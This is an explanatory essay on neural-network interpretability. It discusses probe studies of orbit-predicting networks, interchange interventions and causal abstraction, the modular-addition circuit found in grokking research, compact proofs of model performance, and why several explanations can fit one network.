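Liu and colleagues got a network that calculates forces only when they combined continuous inputs with a limited context, which is the number of past positions the network can use. Applying Newton's law requires only two, as in the worked example. They trained networks with different contexts on simulated orbits, then used linear probes (linear functions fitted to a network's internal activity) to look for the force and for the numbers that describe the ellipse's shape and orientation. The table gives the approximate R² of the best probes.

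| | Context of 2 positions | Context of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Ellipse | 0.9 | 0.998 |

An R² of 0.9 means a typical error of 32% of the quantity's standard deviation, while 0.999 means 3%. As the context lengthened between the two extremes, the probes gradually got better at recovering the ellipse and worse at recovering the force.

The networks with longer contexts also predicted orbits more accurately. Liu and colleagues explain that fitting an ellipse is less sensitive to noise. If one of only two positions is off by 0.001, the planet's apparent movement per step is off by 0.001 too. Without gravity, that error would grow to about 0.05 after 50 steps. With 100 positions, such errors largely average out. Choosing between these networks by accuracy would therefore favor the one that represents the force less precisely.

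Smoothness would not have identified the force network either. Both networks received continuous coordinates, and Liu and colleagues did not compare their Lipschitz constants. The law is far from smooth near the sun, because the slope of 1/r² is −2/r³. In their data, r could range from 0.1 to 3.6, so the steepness of the force could range from about 0.04 to 2,000. A preference for internal quantities that change slowly would favour the ellipse, because the numbers that describe it stay constant as the planet moves.

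Liu and colleagues describe the ellipse network as a curve-fitter that lacks true scientific understanding. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) gives a reason to be more generous, arguing that Kepler understood the orbits better when he derived the astronomer Tycho Brahe's tables from a compact geometric model. The ellipse is also correct for every undisturbed orbit around a single sun, so a network that uses it can match the target function on all of them.

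The two methods give different predictions after a disturbance. Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 and a push makes it 10% faster. Under Newton's law, it then moves out to a distance of about 1.53. A network that calculates the force from the last two positions would follow the new orbit as soon as both positions came after the push. A network that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions would at first use positions from both the old orbit and the new one. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a network that has found the mechanism can handle very unfamiliar situations, but they did not test their networks on a disturbance like this.

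A heavier sun would be a harder test for the force network. In all the training data, G times the sun's mass was 1. Two positions show where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but not how strongly the sun pulls it. If the sun's mass doubled, a network with a context of two would still use the old force. A context of 100 positions would show the stronger pull, but a network trained on only one sun might not use that information. The force network has at most learned how this sun's pull depends on position, since its training data couldn't show how gravity depends on mass.

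### What the probes leave open

A linear probe can detect only the quantities that testers choose to look for. Liu and colleagues chose forces and ellipses because they already knew the physics, and they list this as a limitation. If a network had used some other method to predict orbits, their probes would not have revealed it.

The scores also do not show which information a network has. The force depends only on the current position, and with a fixed sun, the last two positions determine the whole ellipse. Every network with a context of at least two therefore received enough information to calculate both the force and the ellipse. An R² of 0.999 means that a linear function can calculate the force from the network's activity, but the network may not use the force. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) found that, in Othello and a world of moving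 discs, a probe's accuracy in reading a state did not predict whether editing that state would change the output correctly.

The same caution applies to *JEPA-Anything* (2026), which reports that a network trained on simulated orbits recovered another of Kepler's laws. Under this law, the number of orbits per year is proportional to a^(−3/2), where a is half the length of the ellipse. *JEPA-Anything* compared the frequencies of the network's internal activity with the sizes of the orbits and found an exponent of −1.4991. But any internal quantity that repeats once per orbit would show this relationship, including a copy of the planet's x coordinate.

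Liu and colleagues did not run the inductive bias probe on their own networks, so it is unclear whether the force network would extrapolate by state. Their orbits, with one sun, one planet and one time interval, were also simpler than those of Vafa and colleagues.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, came closer to the original experiment. They kept the 7,000 bins and a long context, but changed the training. Each fine-tuned network received 25 true forces per orbit and had to predict the rest. They measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true directions, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. The ordinary network averaged 0.34 and the best version averaged 0.54, which for a single prediction would mean an error of 57 degrees. The best version was trained to predict changes in position relative to the star, and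 also how its own internal activity would change from one observation to the next. The force points toward the star, so even this network did poorly on an easy task. Each version was trained only once.

Christou and colleagues also found that a network can predict orbits more accurately while being less consistent with physics. On a real orbit, the planet's angular momentum, which depends on its mass, its distance from its star and its sideways speed, stays constant. They gave one network an extra component that compares the positions and movements of the bodies. This reduced its average squared error from 0.203 to 0.063, the lowest of the versions they compared, but the angular momentum in its predictions drifted more, by 0.61 instead of 0.45 on their scale. They also trained a version of the ordinary network to predict angular momentum as an additional task. Over five training runs, this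 reduced its average error from 0.86 to 0.14, so training on a physical quantity can improve forecasts even when the network still receives positions as bins.

None of these experiments varies the conditions across the whole range in which Newton's law holds. *LAWFUL* (Chen, Parker and Arora, 2026) lists the studies by Vafa and Liu among those that leave this question open, and proposes a test for it. The test was tried on a network that predicts radar signals from a person's movements. By the Doppler law, the shift in the radar's frequency is proportional to the person's speed towards or away from the radar. Chen, Parker and Arora multiplied the movement towards or away from the radar by factors between about −1.16 and 1.16, a range based on the fastest speed the radar can measure, and checked whether the predicted frequency shift changed in proportion. A similar test for orbits would vary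 the sun's mass and the planet's distance and compare the network's predictions with Newton's law at each setting.

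## Can looking inside the network settle the question?

No test of inputs and outputs can distinguish the grill network that has a unit for the flame from the table that lists all 32 answers. Researchers have to examine a network's internal activity to find out whether its computation corresponds to a mechanism. They can record every unit, set any unit to any value and repeat a run exactly, but it is hard to find a description of the computation that is both simple enough to understand and true of that network.

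### Information that a network holds but does not use

A probe is a second model that researchers train to predict some quantity from a network's internal activity. The linear probes for forces and ellipses in the orbit networks are examples. Even if a probe succeeds, the network may not use the information.

Suppose a network adds three digits, x, y and z. Its three hidden units hold x, y + z and x + y. The output unit adds the first two and gives the third a weight of zero. A probe can read x + y perfectly from the third unit, but changing this unit never changes the output.

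In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger and colleagues found a similar pattern in BERT. The network had to judge how two sentences relate, for example whether "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". Probes could predict how the objects of the two sentences relate from almost every part of the network the researchers examined, even after they corrected for how well the same probes could learn random labels. But when they altered the activity directly, only a few places affected the answer in the way this information should.

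Wang and Boddeti (2022), in *Do learned representations respect causal relationships?*, also examined internal activity without altering it, but they looked for a causal relation between two quantities. They trained image networks to predict labels such as floor colour and wall colour, using images selected so that one label caused the other or the two were unrelated. A separate network, trained on artificial data with known causal directions, then classified the relation between the activity for one label and the activity for the other. In most cases the result matched the relation between the labels, though the match got worse when the image networks overfitted. In an unaltered collection of faces, where smiling seemed to weakly affect how visible the eyes are, only about 20% of the results matched.

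The judging network was right about 75% of the time on kinds of relationship it had not seen in training, compared with 33% for guessing. It also relies on the causal direction being simpler than the reverse, which isn't always true, as in the shed example. And activity that predicts a label well must vary with that label, so it will tend to show whatever pattern links the two labels. The results are therefore better evidence that the activity reflects the labels than that the networks use a causal relation.

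### Swapping activity between two runs

Copying activity from one run into another, as He and colleagues did with their parity networks, is called an interchange intervention. It can test whether a network uses a piece of information in the way a proposed algorithm says. For the network that adds three digits, it works like this:

1. State a hypothesis, such as that the network first adds x and y, holds the result in a certain group of units, and then adds z.
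2. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the activity of that group.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3), but replace the group's activity with the recorded activity.
4. Check whether the output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, as the hypothesis predicts, instead of the usual 6.

If every such swap has the predicted result for every intermediate value, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler causal model in which interventions have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network. Three digits give 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs, so a computer can try them all.

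A single pair is not enough. The table shows how the output for (1, 2, 3) after a swap depends on what the group of units contributes to the sum.

| The group contributes | Activity copied from (4, 5, 6) | Activity copied from (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 7 |
| y | 9 | 8 |
| z | 9 | 10 |
| x + y | 12 | 9 |
| x + z | 12 | 11 |
| y + z | 12 | 12 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 13 |

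Each digit rises by 3 between (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), so an output of 12 shows that the group contributes two of the digits, but not which two. The other pair of inputs gives a different output for each possible choice of two digits.

Large networks rarely pass every swap. Geiger and colleagues took 1,000 sentence pairs that BERT had judged correctly, tried all million combinations, and looked for the largest set within which every swap worked as a logical algorithm predicted. They found sizeable sets for almost every step of the algorithm. The sets were much smaller in a recurrent network that scored 46% on the task, compared with BERT's 88%. This is good evidence that the networks really differ, but the researchers chose each set because its swaps had worked, so the algorithm may not describe what BERT does with other sentences.

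Researchers can also train a network to pass the swap test, as *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) proposes. As with CREDO, passing is then no longer independent evidence.

### A network that adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out almost the entire algorithm of a small transformer trained to add modulo 113. This is like adding on a clock face numbered 0 to 112, so 55 + 71 = 13. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 (113²) possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

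The network adds by rotating around a circle:

1. It turns each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It does the same for b.
2. It combines these into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)).
4. It does this for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, adds up the scores and chooses the answer with the highest total.

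Adding 113 to a number moves it around the circle exactly k times, back to where it started, so the network never has to subtract 113. The right answer scores 1 for each k. With only one value of k, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, and a little noise could push it above the right answer. With all five values of k, weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores about 2.6.

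Nanda and colleagues supported this account by examining the weights and replacing parts of the network. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a simple formula in sines and cosines with a single value of k. Replacing the activity of these units with the formula's values raised the error by only 3% and did not change accuracy. The sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and using it in place of those scores reduced the average error on the test pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing the ten directions of activity that carry the sines and cosines made the network worse than random guessing.

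These errors are small enough to show that the network and the sum of five cosines both get all of the roughly 8,900 test pairs right. The error on a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. If either chose a wrong answer for even one test pair, that probability would be at most one half, and its average error would be at least 7.7 × 10⁻⁵, which is larger than the errors measured. The account of the network's interior is slightly less complete, because 79 hidden units and 5% of the variation do not fit it well. But removing the poorly fitting part of the scores improves them, so that part is probably noise.

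Looking inside also revealed progress that test accuracy did not reflect. The network had memorized its training pairs after about 1,400 passes through them. Over the next 8,000 passes, the circular algorithm gradually formed, while the error on the test pairs hardly changed. Accuracy on those pairs jumped only when weight decay removed the memorized answers. Weight decay was one of the remedies Fahlman had suggested in 1992, and without it or a similar penalty these networks never learned to add new pairs.

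The analysis took a lot of manual work, and Nanda and colleagues did not expect it to scale to larger models without automation. Their progress measures also depend on knowing the finished algorithm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still describes this sudden late learning as the setting where researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely. The account does not necessarily apply to other networks trained on the same task, since some use another algorithm, the Pizza, which *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) calls unfamiliar but interpretable.

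### Proofs in place of samples

If researchers understand a network's algorithm, they may be able to prove that it works on inputs they have not tried. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this for 151 small transformers that find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million, are few enough to check the proofs against the true accuracy.

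The networks use attention to find the largest number and then copy it. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by 1. Because attention averages what it copies, the researchers could prove that the network is right on a sequence such as 50, 7, 31, 20 if it is right on every simpler sequence that has the same largest and last numbers and at most one other number from the original. This reduces the number of cases to check from about 64⁴ to about 64³. Shorter proofs use more of the algorithm and treat any part they do not explain as causing the largest possible error.

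| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the shortcut | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention grows with size | 2 million | 70.2% |

Random tests could give a higher figure than 70%, but they would not identify which untested inputs are safe. In these proofs, an input counts as correct only if the proof shows that the network answers it correctly. The proofs also test the explanation, because one that describes the network poorly leaves more unexplained and gives a weaker guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats such proofs as a way to measure how accurate and simple an explanation is.

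The main obstacle is that each part of a network has small errors that the explanation does not cover. These errors mostly cancel in practice, but a proof has to assume that they all add up unless it includes a reason why they cancel. The same problem makes the product of norms a very loose upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. One of the 102 proof strategies, which bounded some of the unexplained errors crudely, guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%. Gross and colleagues studied only one-layer networks, but they suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors do not build up, which would make proofs for large networks very difficult.

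### Several explanations of one network

Suppose the hidden units of the adding network hold x, y and z, and the output unit adds all three at once. If we copy the units for x and y together from (2, 4, 7) into the run on (1, 2, 3), the output is 9, as it would be if the network added x and y first. If we copy the units for y and z together, the output is 12, as if it added those two first. Both hypotheses pass all million swaps. Even if we call both right, because a sum of three numbers contains every partial sum, we cannot learn the order of the steps from the swaps, and that order is what the hypotheses were about.

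Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how often this happens. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One can compute it as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". The researchers then searched for explanations in two ways:

- They looked for circuits, parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is removed. They found 85 perfect ones. On average, each allowed 535.8 different interpretations of its units as logic gates, or 45,543 in all.
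- They started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where swaps would confirm them. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

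An explanation can match the four basic inputs of "exclusive or" by accident much more easily than the 12,769 pairs in modular addition. The full network also may not rely on a circuit that works alone. To check whether the problem was limited to tiny tasks, Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They could not search the earlier layers, so they do not know whether any of these circuits extends to a valid one for the whole network.

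Méloux and colleagues also consider whether it matters that several explanations can fit the same network. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions, and physicists use both. An engineer who only wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that works, but someone who wants to know whether the network computes its answer in the same steps as the real mechanism needs more. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring explanations to account for every part of the network, including the parts they leave out, and testing them in several independent ways. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one.

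### Mappings flexible enough to fit anything

In most networks, a value such as x + y is spread over many units, so researchers cannot isolate it by copying a few of them. They first transform a layer's activity into new coordinates, swap some of the coordinates, and transform the result back. Distributed alignment search trains the transformation so that as many swaps as possible have the predicted effect. It normally allows only linear transformations, such as rotations, although the definition of causal abstraction does not require them to be linear.

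In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without such a restriction, almost any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of almost any network that solves the task. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activity in each layer, and that each layer has some activity that leads to each possible output. The transformation can then act as a look-up table that stores, for each combination of swapped and unswapped coordinates, an activity that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. Because the table produces the match, the swaps give no evidence about how the network computes.

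Such transformations can also be learned in practice. In one experiment, language models had to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm first works out the order of the names and then picks the right name. With a flexible transformation, 100% of the swaps on held-out sentences had the predicted effect, even in untrained models with random weights. In a simpler task about whether pairs of inputs are equal, an untrained network reached over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

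Two further results are more encouraging. The flexible transformation mostly failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, so testing on new kinds of input can reveal that a transformation is acting as a look-up table. Linear transformations also distinguished trained models from untrained ones much better than the flexible one did. In the largest model, their success rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and came close to 100% only at the end of training.

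Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive that researchers should use only linear transformations, but say they cannot justify this formally. Linear transformations sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model itself was right, so they may also have learned part of the task. There is also strong evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly, which a linear transformation could miss. Sutter and colleagues recommend using only linear transformations if there is reason to believe the relevant information is stored linearly, and otherwise weighing how well a transformation fits against how complex it is.

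Researchers could also restrict the values they put into the network to those that arise when it runs, which *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests may be more natural. This rules out arbitrary values, but a swap can still combine values from two runs into a state that no input would produce.

### The same picture from different interiors

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks whose pictures of a skull look identical. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs a colour. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. The researchers trained the second, a network with the same architecture, from random weights to reproduce the first one's colours.

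There is only one picture, so the researchers could plot the activity of each hidden unit as an image. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the two halves become symmetrical only at the output, after twelve layers of irregular patterns. Changing single weights in the evolved network could make the mouth taller or close one eye, whereas in the trained network it only distorted the picture.

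One could object that the trained network is just as orderly but stores its information in different coordinates, as in the linear networks of Braun and colleagues. Kumar and colleagues reply that the difference remained when they plotted the activity in other coordinates and changed the weights in random directions. But they judged order and disorder mainly by eye and studied only three pictures in depth. The evolved networks are also an unusual standard of comparison, because they came from many generations of people choosing the pictures that looked interesting.

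The difference doesn't matter to anyone who only wants the right colour at each pixel. Kumar and colleagues argue that it matters when a network has to learn something new or handle inputs that are rare in its training data. The experiments with weights support the claim about further changes to the network, but they don't test the claim about rare inputs, because the training data covered the whole picture.

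Kumar and colleagues cite an old language model, GPT-3, as an example. It added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but got the total wrong in all three trials with chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that it did not use one general procedure for addition. The researchers acknowledge that such errors become harder to find in newer models, but argue that a network could stop making them and still be disordered inside.
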